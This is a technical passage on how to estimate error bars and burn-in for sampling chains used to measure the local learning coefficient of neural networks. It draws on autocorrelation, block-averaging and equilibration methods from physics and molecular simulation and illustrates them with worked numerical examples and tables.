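Neal Madras and Alan Sokal proposed choosing the window W from the data. The researcher increases W one lag at a time and stops once W is at least c times the current estimate of τ + 1/2. A common choice is c = 5, which includes more than 99 per cent of the sum when the autocorrelation decays purely exponentially.

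Wolff chooses the window W by balancing the two errors. Leaving out the tail causes a relative error of about e^(−W/D) in the variance of the average, where D is the number of steps in which the correlation shrinks by a factor of e. The noise causes a relative error of about 2√(W/T). Wolff's program assumes that D is S times the estimated τ + 1/2, with S between 1 and 2, and picks a window near the minimum of the two errors' sum. If D is 1,000 and T is 100,000, the best window is about 2,300 lags. The error bar is still uncertain by about 20 per cent, although the chain is 100 times as long as D. For runs that are not much longer than D, Wolff considers an error estimate "hardly possible".

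Physicists still use this method. *Global Analysis of Nuclear Parton Distribution Functions using Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to chains that fit the distribution of quarks and gluons inside nuclei. Wolff also recommends plotting the estimated autocorrelation time against W and checking by eye that it levels off around the chosen window. This check matters a lot for weight chains because the recorded loss is noisy.

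### Losing the start and drawing afresh

Burn-in has to last until the starting point no longer affects the average, whereas g depends on how long a chain at equilibrium takes to produce a nearly independent value. In a single quadratic direction the two times agree, because the loss approaches equilibrium at the same rate as its correlations decay. With many directions they can differ greatly.

*pyerrors* (2022), which describes a Python package for error analysis, distinguishes the exponential autocorrelation time, which is the longest decay time in the system, from the integrated autocorrelation time, which is specific to one observable. If the chain is too short to reveal an observable's link to the slowest motions, the estimate of its integrated time will be too small.

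τ is especially easy to underestimate in a chain that starts at w*. Take a hypothetical network with 100 stiff directions whose loss relaxes in 700 steps and 10 soft ones that need 70,000. Each direction adds 1/2 to the LLC, so the true value is 55. At equilibrium τ would be about 7,000. But in a chain of 20,000 steps the soft directions have barely spread, so they contribute almost nothing to the fluctuations. A researcher measures a τ of about 700, discards the first 5,000 steps, and averages the rest. Ten such chains give an LLC of about 50.8 with a standard error of 0.7, which is six standard errors too low.

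Wolff advises checking afterwards that the discarded stretch was much longer than the autocorrelation times found in the remainder. This chain passes, with a burn-in seven times the measured τ. A burn-in that is short relative to τ is a clear warning, but passing the check is only weak evidence that the chain has equilibrated. Conversely, a chain that began at a random draw from the localized posterior would need no burn-in, even if it moved so slowly that g was very large.

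Physicists who simulate quarks on a lattice correct their error estimates for slow motions that they can barely detect. *First results on QCD+QED with C\* boundary conditions* (2022) takes the longest integrated autocorrelation time of any measured observable as an estimate of the exponential autocorrelation time. For every other observable, it uses the measured correlations up to the last positive value, then adds an exponential tail that decays with that longer time. For a weight chain, the squared distance from w\* could supply the longer time, since soft directions dominate it. The tail would widen the error bar, but the average loss would still be too low.

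### Structure instead of energy

Energy poses a similar problem in molecular simulation. Bond lengths fluctuate quickly, while a molecule's overall shape may change only rarely, and many shapes have similar energies. *The structural de-correlation time* (Lyman and Zuckerman, 2018) therefore measures how long a molecule's shape takes to decorrelate.

To estimate the structural decorrelation time, one picks a random snapshot from the simulation, groups it with the snapshots most similar to it, sets that group aside, and repeats until there are, for example, ten groups of equal size. One then draws small subsamples of two to ten snapshots separated by a fixed time. Probability theory predicts how much each group's share would vary between subsamples if the snapshots were independent. Snapshots close together in time tend to fall into the same group, so the shares vary more than predicted when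 the separation is too short. The structural decorrelation time is the shortest separation at which the variation matches the prediction.

For dileucine, a small peptide, the time needed to produce an independent structure was about 900 picoseconds, somewhat longer than the roughly 400 picoseconds the molecule typically took to switch between its two main shapes. A one-microsecond simulation therefore contained about 1,100 independent structures. A separate one-nanosecond run was too short, because its structures never showed the variation predicted for independent samples, however far apart they were taken. For a model of the protein calmodulin, with about 40 transitions per run, the estimate was about half the waiting time between transitions. Lyman and Zuckerman trust noisy results only to within a factor of two.

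In *Automated sampling assessment for molecular simulations using the effective sample size* (2018), Zhang, Bhatt and Zuckerman instead compare several independent runs, or equal segments of a long one. For each, they record the fraction of time the molecule spends in each physical state, a set of shapes it moves among quickly. If a state has probability p, its fraction over N independent draws has variance p(1 − p)/N, so the variance observed across runs or segments gives N. They take the smallest N over all states, because the slowest transition limits the whole simulation.

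The estimate depends heavily on how the states are chosen. When Zhang and colleagues divided the shapes of butane into ten arbitrary regions, their estimates of the number of independent draws ranged from 1,256 to 310,260, while the true number was 2,000. A molecule can enter and leave a small region many times without leaving its physical state, so the fraction of time it spends there is deceptively stable. Merging regions with frequent transitions between them gave consistent estimates. Segments that are too short also inflate the estimate because each counts as at least one independent draw, so cutting a run with 10 independent structures into 20 segments gives an estimate of at least 20.

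Lyman and Zuckerman's test is easier to apply to weights than state populations are, because it needs only a distance between snapshots. If a chain is still spreading along soft directions, snapshots close in time are also close in space, so the groups become consecutive stretches of the chain and the chain fails the test even when the loss is level. Perfectly flat directions would also make it fail, although they do not affect the LLC. Measuring distance between the network's outputs on fixed inputs would avoid that false alarm. State populations are useful only if the chain moves between distinct regions, and a chain meant to stay near w* may have just one. Neither test can detect a region that no chain has visited.

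### Evaluation noise in the recorded loss

Because the usual loss trace records mini-batch losses, it would fluctuate even if the weights stood still. Write a for the share of the trace's variance that comes from real movement of the weights. Fresh noise at one step is unrelated to fresh noise at another, so it adds to the variance but not to the covariances. Every correlation from lag 1 on therefore shrinks by the factor a, and the observed statistical inefficiency is

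g_observed = 1 + 2aτ

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) reports a = 0.225 in one experiment. If τ is 1,000, a round number chosen here for illustration, that share gives a g of 451 instead of 2,001. A chain of 100,000 steps would then appear to contain about 222 independent draws, although its weights provide only about 50.

The error bar on the average can still be right. If movement has variance 1, the whole trace has variance 1/0.225, or 4.44. Multiplying this by g = 451 gives 2,004, compared with 2,001 for a noiseless trace. The larger variance offsets the smaller g, and the noise accounts for the remaining difference. An effective sample size from a mini-batch trace is thus valid for the error of the average loss, but it overstates how many independent weight settings the chain visited.

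The compensation works only if the sum includes the whole tail of correlations, and the noise makes that less likely. In the example, the correlation drops from 1 to 0.225 in a single step and then takes thousands of steps to fade. A window based on the running sum stays short because the sum grows slowly. Even with exact correlations, Madras and Sokal's rule with c = 5 stops at lag 260 and gives g = 104, which makes the error bar about half as wide as it should be. Wolff's rule, with S = 1.5 and 100,000 steps, stops at about lag 600 and gives g = 204. The plot Wolff recommends would reveal the mistake, because the estimate is still rising steeply at both lags.

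### Repeated evaluations at the same weights

Cai estimates the LLC by multiplying the variance of the loss by (nβ)², which requires no baseline loss at w*. Evaluation noise adds to that variance, so Cai evaluates the loss several times without moving the weights to separate the noise from the effect of movement.

At each retained step, Cai's program draws K fresh mini-batches and computes the loss on each. The average of the K losses is the recorded value for that step, and their spread s² shows how noisy a single evaluation is. Averaging K evaluations leaves noise with variance s²/K. The corrected estimate is

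(nβ)² · ( variance of the recorded values across steps − average of s²/K )

Cai proves that, for any given path of the weights, this equals on average what noiseless evaluations along the same path would give. The proof does not require equilibrium, and the noise may differ between settings, but the evaluation batches must not influence how the chain moves. The ordinary loss trace violates this condition because the batch that supplies the recorded loss also supplies the gradient, so the formula 1 + 2aτ is only approximate for that trace.

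Cai first tested the correction on two small losses, u² and u²v², which both have an LLC of 1/2. The chains ran for 100,000 steps at nβ = 10,000, with 30 per cent burn-in and K = 64. Artificial noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 should add 6.25 to the uncorrected estimate.

| Estimate (average of five runs) | u² | u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss above the known minimum | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Mean loss above the lowest recorded loss | 11.0 | 11.0 |
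| Variance, uncorrected | 6.83 | 6.68 |
| Variance, corrected | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Expected variance result at these settings | 0.554 | 0.425 |

The corrected values match the expected ones within their scatter. The expected values differ from 1/2 because of the finite step size in the first case and the finite temperature in the second. Using the lowest recorded loss as the baseline fails badly because the lowest of many noisy values is almost always too low, and nβ magnifies the error.

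Correcting for noise does not fix an estimate from a chain that has not equilibrated. When Cai reduced the step size by a factor of 500 on u²v², the corrected estimate was 4.1 and varied widely between runs. The estimate from the mean loss above the true minimum, which contains no evaluation noise, was 3.3. These chains started at a higher loss than the minimum, and their loss had not yet come down.

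Cai then trained five small networks to classify the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, saved each one after every epoch, and ran five chains from each checkpoint. Averaged over the five networks, the results were:

| Epoch | Uncorrected variance | Corrected variance | Share due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,084 | 1,385 | 55.1% |
| 40 | 801 | 180 | 77.5% |
| 100 | 559 | 228 | 59.2% |

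Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell in all five networks while the corrected estimate rose. The noise shrank as training went on, which hid the rise. In each network, the corrected estimate reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49 and had risen by 28 to 39 per cent by the end. Cai repeated the comparison at four localization strengths, and the late rise appeared in 19 of 20 cases.

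The rise is good evidence that noise can reverse the apparent direction of a curve, but weaker evidence that the networks became more complex. A mid-training checkpoint may lie on a slope, and a slope alone makes the loss vary as the weights move. After Cai subtracted the part of the loss explained by the slope, the late rise remained in only two of the five networks at the main localization strength. Cai therefore presents the number as a diagnostic at a chosen scale, not as an LLC. All five networks also share the same design.

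### What the noise share means for a single batch

The 77.5 per cent applies to the average Cai took at every step over 512 batches of 64 examples, or 32,768 evaluations. The noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so on one batch of 64 it would be 512 times as large and make up about 99.94 per cent of the total variance. On one batch of 1,024, the size Cai used for the gradients, noise would make up about 99.1 per cent, which leaves a = 0.009.

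The automatic windows fail when *a* is this small. The table assumes τ = 1,000 and exactly known correlations, with Wolff's rule applied to 100,000 steps.

| What the trace contains | a | True g | g from Madras and Sokal (c = 5) | g from Wolff (S = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless loss | 1 | 2,001 | 1,987 | 1,956 |
| Average of 512 batches of 64 | 0.225 | 451 | 104 | 204 |
| One batch of 1,024 | 0.009 | 19 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

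In the last row, both rules stop after three lags and the losses look independent, so the error bar is about four times too small. The first-negative rule does no better on short chains. With 4,000 steps, each estimated correlation has a random error of about 0.016, which is larger than the 0.009 correlation the rule is supposed to detect, so a negative estimate appears almost immediately.

These shares depend on the inverse temperature as well as the batch. At epoch 40, real movement in Cai's chains changed the loss by only about 0.0013 (one standard deviation), while the noise from a single batch of 64 was about 0.056. At nβ = 30, real movement in a network with an LLC of 100 would change the loss by about 0.33, and the same noise would account for only 3 per cent of the variance. Researchers therefore have to measure a for each set-up. They can get a rough value by evaluating the loss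 on several fresh batches at a few dozen points along the chain.

If a is small, two remedies take little compute. The first, for small datasets, is to compute the full loss at intervals. For MNIST, evaluating all 60,000 training examples takes less than twice the compute of Cai's 32,768 evaluations and leaves no evaluation noise. The second is to average the existing trace over short stretches before computing correlations. According to RDocumentation, Geyer's estimators remain valid for such averages, even when each stretch is too short to be independent of the next. With a = 0.009 and τ = 1,000, averaging over stretches of 100 steps removes 99 per cent of the noise variance and hardly any of the movement. The real share of the variance rises to nearly one half, and Madras and Sokal's window then includes about nine-tenths of the correlation it should.

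## Block averaging: error bars from longer and longer blocks

Block averaging gives an error bar for the mean loss without summing estimated correlations. The researcher cuts the trace into consecutive blocks, averages each block, and treats the block averages as independent measurements. Neighbouring blocks are still correlated near their shared edge, but this matters less as the blocks get longer. In *Error estimates on averages of correlated data* (1989), Flyvbjerg and Petersen turned this into a simple procedure that repeatedly doubles the block length.

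### Averaging in pairs

1. Take the n recorded losses and compute their standard deviation σ. If they were independent, the error of their mean would be σ/√(n − 1).
2. Replace each pair of neighbouring values with its average, which leaves half as many values. The Python package pyblock drops the last value when the number is odd.
3. Compute the apparent error again from the new values, and repeat until only a few are left.
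4. Plot the apparent error against block length, and use the level at which it stops rising.

At each stage, with n blocks whose averages have standard deviation σ:

apparent error = σ/√(n − 1)

uncertainty of that error = apparent error/√(2(n − 1))

*Ab Initio Exact Calculation of Strongly Correlated Nucleonic Matter* (2025) uses both formulas for a Monte Carlo simulation of nuclear matter, where the error levels off at blocks of about 1,024 samples.

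The apparent error rises because neighbouring values are correlated. If two neighbours each have variance σ² and their covariance is γ, their average has variance (σ² + γ)/2. Averaging pairs halves the number of values, so the squared error goes from roughly σ²/n to (σ² + γ)/n. Each doubling adds γ/n, and the curve is flat once neighbouring blocks are uncorrelated. *Standard error estimation by an automated blocking method* (Jonsson, 2018) proves that the apparent error approaches the true one for any long enough stationary series whose correlations fade to zero at long lags.

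Choosing a block length is like choosing the window for a sum of correlations, because the variance of a block average includes the correlations at all lags t shorter than the block length b, with weights 1 − t/b. Clark, Cole and Michel (2024), in *Robust Automated Truncation Point Selection for Molecular Simulations*, describe ordinary blocking as a version of this weighted sum that takes little computation but is noisy. Overlapping blocks reduce the noise.

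### One chain with a plateau and one without

For correlations that shrink by a factor of e every D steps, Deserno (2019), in *Analytical expressions for the blocking error of exponentially correlated Gaussian data*, derived the whole curve. When D is much longer than one step, the result is approximately

(apparent error/error without correlations)² = 2D · [ 1 − (D/b) · (1 − e^(−b/D)) ]

The table applies this to the stiff direction of the earlier three-direction example, which contributes 0.5 to the LLC and has a D of about 670 steps. One chain keeps 262,144 steps after burn-in, and the other keeps 1,500, as with Carroll and colleagues' settings. Both are at equilibrium and free of mini-batch noise. The entries are typical apparent errors of the LLC estimate, adjusted for each chain's finite length.

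| Block length | Blocks in long chain | Apparent error | Blocks in short chain | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 0.0014 | 1,500 | 0.012 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 0.011 | 23 | 0.10 ± 0.01 |
| 256 | 1,024 | 0.021 | 5 | 0.19 ± 0.07 |
| 512 | 512 | 0.028 ± 0.001 | 2 | 0.27 ± 0.19 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 0.035 ± 0.002 | | |
| 4,096 | 64 | 0.046 ± 0.004 | | |
| 8,192 | 32 | 0.048 ± 0.006 | | |
| 16,384 | 16 | 0.049 ± 0.009 | | |
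| True error | | 0.050 | | 0.52 |

In the long chain, the estimated error levels off near the true value once blocks reach about 4,096 steps. In the short chain, it keeps rising until only two blocks are left. The last estimate is about half the true error, which is as large as the LLC contribution the chain is supposed to measure.

Finding a plateau takes a chain much longer than 1,500 steps. With blocks of ten relaxation times, the error bar is still about 5 per cent too small, and with 30 such blocks it is uncertain by about 13 per cent. Those 30 blocks span 300 relaxation times, or about 200,000 steps here. Even if the relaxation time were only 300 steps, 1,500 steps would cover only five relaxation times.

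When the plateau is missing, either the correlations last about as long as the longest usable blocks or the trace is still drifting. Steady drift and correlations that outlast the blocks both make the apparent error grow by a factor of about √2 with each doubling of block length, so the curve alone can't distinguish them. Grossfield, Patrone and colleagues (2019), in *Best Practices for Quantification of Uncertainty and Sampling Quality in Molecular Simulations*, advise against trusting either the mean or its error bar when the observable mostly rises or falls during the run.

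### Stopping automatically

Jonsson's automated version replaces the visual search for a plateau with a statistical test. For a series of 2^d values, the program computes σ² and γ at every block length, along with the score

n · [ γ/σ² + (n − 1)/n² ]²

The second term in the bracket corrects for the fact that γ, estimated from a finite sample, is slightly negative on average even when the values are independent. For each block length, the program adds up the scores at that length and all longer ones. If no correlation remains, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per length included. The program picks the shortest block length at which the sum falls below a chosen percentile of that distribution, usually the 95th, and reports the error estimated at that length. The whole calculation takes at most about 12 arithmetic operations per recorded value.

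Jonsson tested the method on 6,080 artificial series with known errors. These tests led to a rule of thumb that the first digit of the squared error is right once the series is about 20 correlation times long, and the second after about 25,000. This looks optimistic, because Jonsson's own fitted curve for exponentially decaying correlations implies that the squared error is typically off by 66 per cent at 20 correlation times and 10 per cent at 25,000. The method is still in use. *A Residence-Time Approach for Determining Position-Dependent Diffusivities from Biased Molecular Simulations* applies it to molecular trajectories and finds close agreement with a separate variance estimate.

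The test works better with mini-batch noise than the automatic windows of the previous section because it includes all the longer blocks. In the earlier single-batch example, where real movement makes up only 0.9 per cent of the trace's variance, the blocking curve is almost flat at first and easy to mistake for a plateau. In a trace of 65,536 steps, however, blocks of 128 steps alone add about 120 to the sum, and the limit for all 16 lengths together is about 26, so the program moves on to longer blocks.

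The program can stop while the loss is still drifting. Suppose the recorded loss rises in a perfectly straight line. With 16 blocks left, the summed score is 17.3, above the limit of 9.5, so the test detects the correlation. With eight blocks left, the score is 5.2, below the limit of 7.8, so the program stops and reports an error of about a tenth of the total rise, even though the chain has shown no sign of levelling off. Jonsson requires the user to check beforehand that the series is stationary, but for a chain that started at w*, the user doesn't yet know whether it is.

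### Motions slower than the whole run

A clear plateau can also appear when the true error is much larger than the plateau value. Blocking compares each block average with the average of the whole run. A slow motion that barely changes during the run shifts all of these averages by nearly the same amount, so the shift cancels. Jonsson's formulas include this effect, giving the expected variance among block averages as their true variance minus the variance of the overall mean.

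The softest direction of the earlier example relaxes in about 1.5 million steps and contributes 0.115 to the LLC at equilibrium. Suppose the 262,144-step chain samples this direction as well as the stiff one, starting from a random draw from the localized posterior. The slow motion raises the true error from 0.05 to about 0.17, but the error estimated from blocks of 8,192 steps rises only from 0.048 to 0.049. The plateau looks just as convincing, but its error bar is less than a third of the correct size.

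If the chain starts at w* instead, the soft direction mainly causes a bias. The chain hardly spreads along this direction during the run, so the direction contributes about 0.009 on average rather than 0.115. The estimate is therefore too low by about 0.106, which is about twice the error bar read from the plateau.

### Error bars from several chains

Independent chains give a more reliable error bar. The researcher computes one LLC estimate per chain, takes the standard deviation s of the K estimates, and reports s/√K. This method doesn't require a block length or a correlation time, because the scatter between chain averages already reflects correlations within each chain. It also reflects slow motions that differ between chains. In the example where chains start from random posterior draws, their estimates would scatter by the full 0.17.

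The method also works when each chain is too short for blocking. LLC estimates from eight of the 1,500-draw chains would scatter by about 0.52, giving their mean an error of 0.18, known to within about 27 per cent. This rough estimate still shows that the LLC is poorly determined, whereas blocking within one chain would understate the error.

Researchers who run molecular simulations agree. Clark and colleagues warn that error estimates from single runs are probably severe underestimates because molecules get trapped in local energy minima. Wan, Sinclair and Coveney (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in classical molecular dynamics*, also base their error estimates on ensembles of runs. One can also treat each run as a block. *The ribosome lowers the entropic penalty of protein folding* joins its independent simulations end to end and checks that the error levels off at blocks longer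 than one simulation. For sets of ten simulations, the final error bar comes from ten blocks.

With only a few chains, the confidence interval has to be wide because s itself is uncertain. For roughly Gaussian estimates, Grossfield and colleagues get a 95 per cent interval by multiplying the standard error by 2.57 for six runs and by 2.23 for eleven. These factors come from Student's t-distribution, which gives 4.30 for three chains, the number Cullen and colleagues used. Grossfield and colleagues suggest plotting the individual results when there are fewer than ten runs.

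They also ask for independent starting configurations, or at least a statement that the error applies only to runs from one particular start. Chains around trained weights normally all start at w*, so short ones share the same bias, and neither blocking nor the scatter between chains includes it. Ten of the 262,144-step chains started at w* would have a combined error bar of about 0.016 and would still be too low by 0.106. (Whether agreement between chains can serve as a test of equilibration is a separate question, taken up under the comparison of several chains.)

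### Mini-batches in a repeating order

Lau and colleagues shuffle the dataset once and cut it into a sequence of mini-batches, instead of drawing a fresh random batch at every step. If a chain runs past the last batch and starts again at the first, the batches repeat in the same order. Some batches are harder than others, so their losses are higher on every pass. The loss trace then has a repeating pattern whose period P is the number of batches in one pass.

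Jonsson's proof requires correlations to fade at long lags, but here they return at P steps, 2P steps and so on. This repetition also changes the blocking curve. At fixed weights, the differences between batches cancel exactly over a full pass. When blocks are much shorter than a pass, the method treats these differences as random noise, which makes the apparent error too large. As the blocks approach one pass in length, this part of the error shrinks towards zero, so the curve can dip before the slower movement of the weights makes it rise again. A researcher who stops at the early flat stretch would be measuring the differences between batches.

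Blocks should therefore span whole passes. The easiest way is to average the trace over each complete pass, then combine those averages in pairs. Repeated doubling from single steps produces whole-pass blocks only if P is a power of two. Using whole passes leaves very few blocks when the dataset is large. For example, a chain with 1,500 retained steps and 1,000 batches per pass contains only one complete pass.

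An incomplete pass can also bias the LLC estimate itself. Suppose 60,000 examples form 1,000 batches of 60, and the batch losses typically differ from the full loss by about 0.058, similar to the noise Cai measured. A chain that keeps 1,500 losses counts half the batches twice. With β = 1/log n, nβ is about 5,450, and the LLC estimate typically shifts by 3.3 in either direction. If all chains use the same batch order and keep the same steps, they all shift by the same amount, so the scatter between them does not reflect the shift.

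Keeping a whole number of passes after burn-in removes nearly all of this shift. Another remedy is to subtract the loss at w* on each batch from the chain's loss on the same batch. Recording the losses at w* takes one pass without gradients. Near w*, the subtraction cancels most of the difference between easy and hard batches at every step. It also helps a chain that ends before its first full pass, because the chain's average still depends on which batches it used, even though its trace has no repeating pattern.

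## Choosing the burn-in automatically

Autocorrelation and blocking give an error bar for the part of a chain that the researcher keeps, so the researcher must first decide how much to discard. The LLC estimate is too low if the burn-in is too short and noisier if it is too long. Several algorithms compute the burn-in length from the trace.

### Bias against noise

Clark and colleagues define the best cut as the one that minimises the root-mean-square error, measured against the value an infinitely long run would give. Over many repeated runs:

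(root-mean-square error)² = bias² + variance

Both terms are easy to calculate for a weight chain with a single relaxation time D. If the chain has T steps, a burn-in of B steps and a true LLC of λ, then approximately:

bias = −λ · D/(T − B) · e^(−B/D)

variance = 2Dλ/(T − B)

The table applies this to a hypothetical network with 200 stiff directions, an LLC of 100, a relaxation time of 670 steps and a chain of 20,000 steps.

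| Burn-in (steps) | Bias | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.4 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | −0.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,550 | −0.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Minimising the error gives a best burn-in of about (D/2) · ln λ, or 1,540 steps. Averaging K chains reduces the variance but does not change the bias, so the best burn-in grows to (D/2) · ln(Kλ), or about 2,310 steps for ten chains. An algorithm that chooses the best burn-in for each chain separately will therefore choose one that is slightly too short for the average of the chains.

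Researchers can't use this formula directly, because they don't know D or λ in advance and real chains have many relaxation times. It is still useful for checking what an algorithm does in a simple case.

### Three algorithms

K. Preston White published the marginal standard error rule (MSER) in 1997. For every candidate burn-in B, the program computes

MSER(B) = (1/(T − B)²) · Σ (L_t − L̄_B)²

The sum runs over the retained losses L_t, and L̄_B is their mean. The program picks the B that gives the smallest value. Apart from a negligible correction, this value is the squared standard error that the mean would have if the retained losses were independent. Cutting off the initial climb lowers it because the remaining losses are less spread out, but further cuts raise it because fewer losses remain.

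White's rule ignores autocorrelation, yet in the example above it finds the best burn-in almost exactly, at about 1,540 steps. With mini-batch noise, it discards too few steps. If only a fraction a of the trace's variance comes from real movement of the weights, the rule discards about the first (D/2) · ln(aλ) steps. With a = 0.009, as in the earlier single-batch example, aλ is 0.9, so the logarithm is negative and the rule keeps every step, leaving the full bias of −3.4.

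John Chodera's method, from 2016, chooses the burn-in that leaves the largest effective sample size:

N_eff(B) = (T − B)/g(B)

Here g(B) is the statistical inefficiency of the retained losses, with the sum of correlations ending at the first negative estimate. As Clark and colleagues point out, N_eff is the variance of the retained losses divided by the estimated variance of their mean. Chodera's method is therefore nearly the same as minimising the standard error with autocorrelation included. The only difference is the variance in the numerator, which a transient also increases, so Chodera's method is slightly less sensitive to transients. The two methods chose the same cut in 81 of 100 artificial series. In several other series, maximising N_eff failed to remove one or a few initial values that were very different from the rest, while minimising the standard error removed them.

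The third method is reverse cumulative averaging, which Bitetti-Putzer, Karplus and Yang (2004), in *Free energy simulations*, tested on a simulated change of ethane into methanol. The program computes the average of the retained data,

R(B) = (1/(T − B)) · Σ L_t, summed from t = B + 1 to T,

starting with the last value and extending backwards. Data from the initial transient enter last, so they cannot contaminate the earlier averages. The program assumes that the final stretch is at equilibrium and has a Gaussian distribution, and it stops where the data deviate from that distribution. Oliveira, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *pyMSER*, describe the boundary as the point where confidence in normality falls below 90 per cent.

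Clark and colleagues object that equilibrium data need not be Gaussian and that a reliable starting stretch may be hard to find. The first objection matters for networks with a low LLC. In the volume calculation behind the estimator, the excess loss at equilibrium follows a gamma distribution whose shape parameter is the LLC, λ, so its skewness is 2/√λ. The skewness is only 0.2 for an LLC of 100 but 2 for an LLC of 1, so a fully equilibrated chain could fail the test. Mini-batch noise that is close to Gaussian would make the trace look more normal, but it would also help hide a drift.

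### Nine versions on artificial binding energies

Clark and colleagues tested nine versions of the marginal standard error rule, all of which pick the cut with the smallest estimated variance of the mean. The versions differ in how much autocorrelation that estimate includes. White's original includes none. Three versions use triangular windows, which give less weight to longer lags and no weight to lags beyond 5 samples, 50 samples or the square root of the number of samples, √N. The other five sum correlations until a stopping criterion applies: Chodera's first-negative criterion, three of Geyer's and a variant of one of Geyer's. None of the nine allows a cut in the last tenth of the data, where the estimates are especially noisy.

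Testing these versions requires series whose true average is known. Clark and colleagues started with 30-nanosecond simulations of five proteins, each with a small molecule bound to it. For each complex, they averaged five repeat runs, fitted one or two decaying exponentials to the initial transient, and estimated the autocorrelation from the last 20 nanoseconds. They then generated 1,000 artificial series per complex with the same transient and correlations but fresh Gaussian noise. They cut each series to 8 nanoseconds (about 10,000 samples), a typical length for such calculations. The transients had half-lives of 0.33 to 1.6 nanoseconds.

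The table gives the root-mean-square error in kilocalories per mole for five of the nine versions.

| Treatment of autocorrelation | T4L | MIF | MDM2-Nutlin | MDM2-Pip2 | PDE2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (White) | 0.105 | 0.411 | 0.743 | 0.408 | 0.308 |
| Window of 50 | 0.105 | 0.178 | 0.434 | 0.159 | 0.280 |
| Window of √N | 0.114 | 0.157 | 0.361 | 0.135 | 0.323 |
| Up to first negative value (Chodera) | 0.131 | 0.157 | 0.293 | 0.125 | 0.469 |
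| Geyer's convex sequence | 0.130 | 0.153 | 0.302 | 0.124 | 0.461 |

Versions that include little autocorrelation cut too early. For MDM2-Pip2, the best fixed cut was at about 4 nanoseconds, but White's rule generally cut before 1 nanosecond, and its error was more than three times Chodera's. A variance estimate that ignores correlations is hardly affected by a slow transient that is small relative to the noise.

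Versions that include autocorrelation more fully are more sensitive to the transient, but their cuts are erratic. For PDE2A, the best cut was at about 1.5 nanoseconds. Chodera's and Geyer's criteria cut some series near that point and others near 7 nanoseconds, which leaves only the last eighth of the run. A slight change in the cut can abruptly shorten the sum of correlations, which lowers the estimated variance and causes the program to select the wrong cut. The same versions sometimes discarded more than half of a strongly correlated series that had no transient.

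Clark and colleagues recommend the √N window as a compromise. On every complex, it was at most 29 per cent worse than the best automatic version. It was never much worse than discarding a fixed 20 per cent, a common default, and was often much better. The accompanying Python package, fjclark's *Robust Equilibration Detection*, uses this window by default, rounded to a whole number of samples. The package also accepts several runs at once, but this feature has been tested less.

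The √N window also helps with mini-batch noise. In the example with 200 stiff directions and a = 0.009, the window is 141 steps long. Independent noise adds nothing to the correlations in that window, so the rule cuts about 1,350 steps, which is close to the best value, whereas White's original rule would cut none.

Keeping only every hundredth sample made all nine versions behave similarly, but it threw away information and moved the best cut earlier. Replacing each run of 100 samples with its average improved White's rule on the series that needed a late cut, but it made the window versions cut erratically on some series.

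An automatic cut also tends to make the error bar too small, because the program selects the cut with the smallest estimated error. On the strongly correlated series without a transient, 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true mean only 44 per cent of the time with White's rule, 71 per cent with the √N window and about 64 per cent with Chodera's and Geyer's criteria. Underestimated autocorrelation causes part of the shortfall. The scatter between chains remains a safer error bar.

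### Tests on gas adsorption

Oliveira and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about White's original rule. Their Python package, pyMSER, applies it to simulations of gas entering porous crystals, which record the amount of gas inside. They compared four methods on the same series for water in a crystal called HKUST-1.

| Method | Start of retained data (million steps) | Gas uptake (mol/kg) |
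|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the second half (Gowers and colleagues) | 25.7 | 39.85 ± 0.56 |
| White's rule (pyMSER) | 26.3 | 39.80 ± 0.56 |
| Reverse cumulative averaging | 59.2 | 40.24 ± 0.24 |
| Chodera's method | 76.9 | 40.07 ± 0.14 |

The first method computes a moving average over the first half of the run and ends the burn-in where that average comes within two standard deviations of the second half's average. This method works only if the second half is at equilibrium. Reverse cumulative averaging and Chodera's method end the burn-in much later, although the resulting uptakes are similar. Oliveira and colleagues also found that the result of reverse cumulative averaging depended strongly on the precision setting the user chose.

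A late cut can be harmless. For carbon dioxide in the same crystal, the uptake appeared to level off after about 2,000 steps. The MSER curve had its first local minimum near step 2,700 and its lowest point near step 13,300, in a series of about 48,600 steps. Cutting at these two points gave uptakes of 22.3 ± 0.3 and 22.4 ± 0.2. pyMSER can cut at the first local minimum to discard less data, but Clark and colleagues found that this minimum came far too early with Chodera's and Geyer's criteria, whose curves are noisy.

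Clark and colleagues attribute the disagreement about White's rule to how visible the transient is. In the adsorption data, the initial rise stands out from the fluctuations, so ignoring autocorrelation does little harm. In the binding-energy data, noise largely hides the transient.

A weight chain can resemble either kind of data. Its loss climbs by λ/(nβ) from its starting value, where λ is the LLC. At equilibrium, the chain's movement makes the loss fluctuate by only about √λ/(nβ). With an LLC of 100 and little mini-batch noise, the climb is about ten times the size of the fluctuations. But noise can hide the slower climb along soft directions much more easily.

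### A trace that climbs on many timescales

All of these algorithms assume that a run has a transient followed by a stationary stretch. Oliveira and colleagues' main assumption is that the series contains a single steady state. A chain with a wide range of curvatures may have no stationary stretch.

A hypothetical network has 60 directions with relaxation times from 100 to 100 million steps, ten directions per factor of ten. Its LLC is 30 if the penalty is negligible. After 100,000 steps, the expected loss corresponds to an LLC of 16.3 and is still rising. The table shows approximate results for each method on this expected curve, first without noise and then with independent noise of standard deviation 6 in LLC units (0.2 in the loss at nβ = 30). As in the tests by Clark and colleagues, White's rule and the √N version exclude cuts in the last tenth of the run.

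| Method | Discarded, no noise | LLC estimate | Discarded, with noise | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White's rule | 90% | 16.1 | 2% | 14.3 |
| √N window | 90% | 16.1 | 65% | 15.8 |
| Chodera's method | 0% | 14.1 | about half | 15.6 |
| Reverse cumulative averaging | no valid stretch | none | very little | about 14 |

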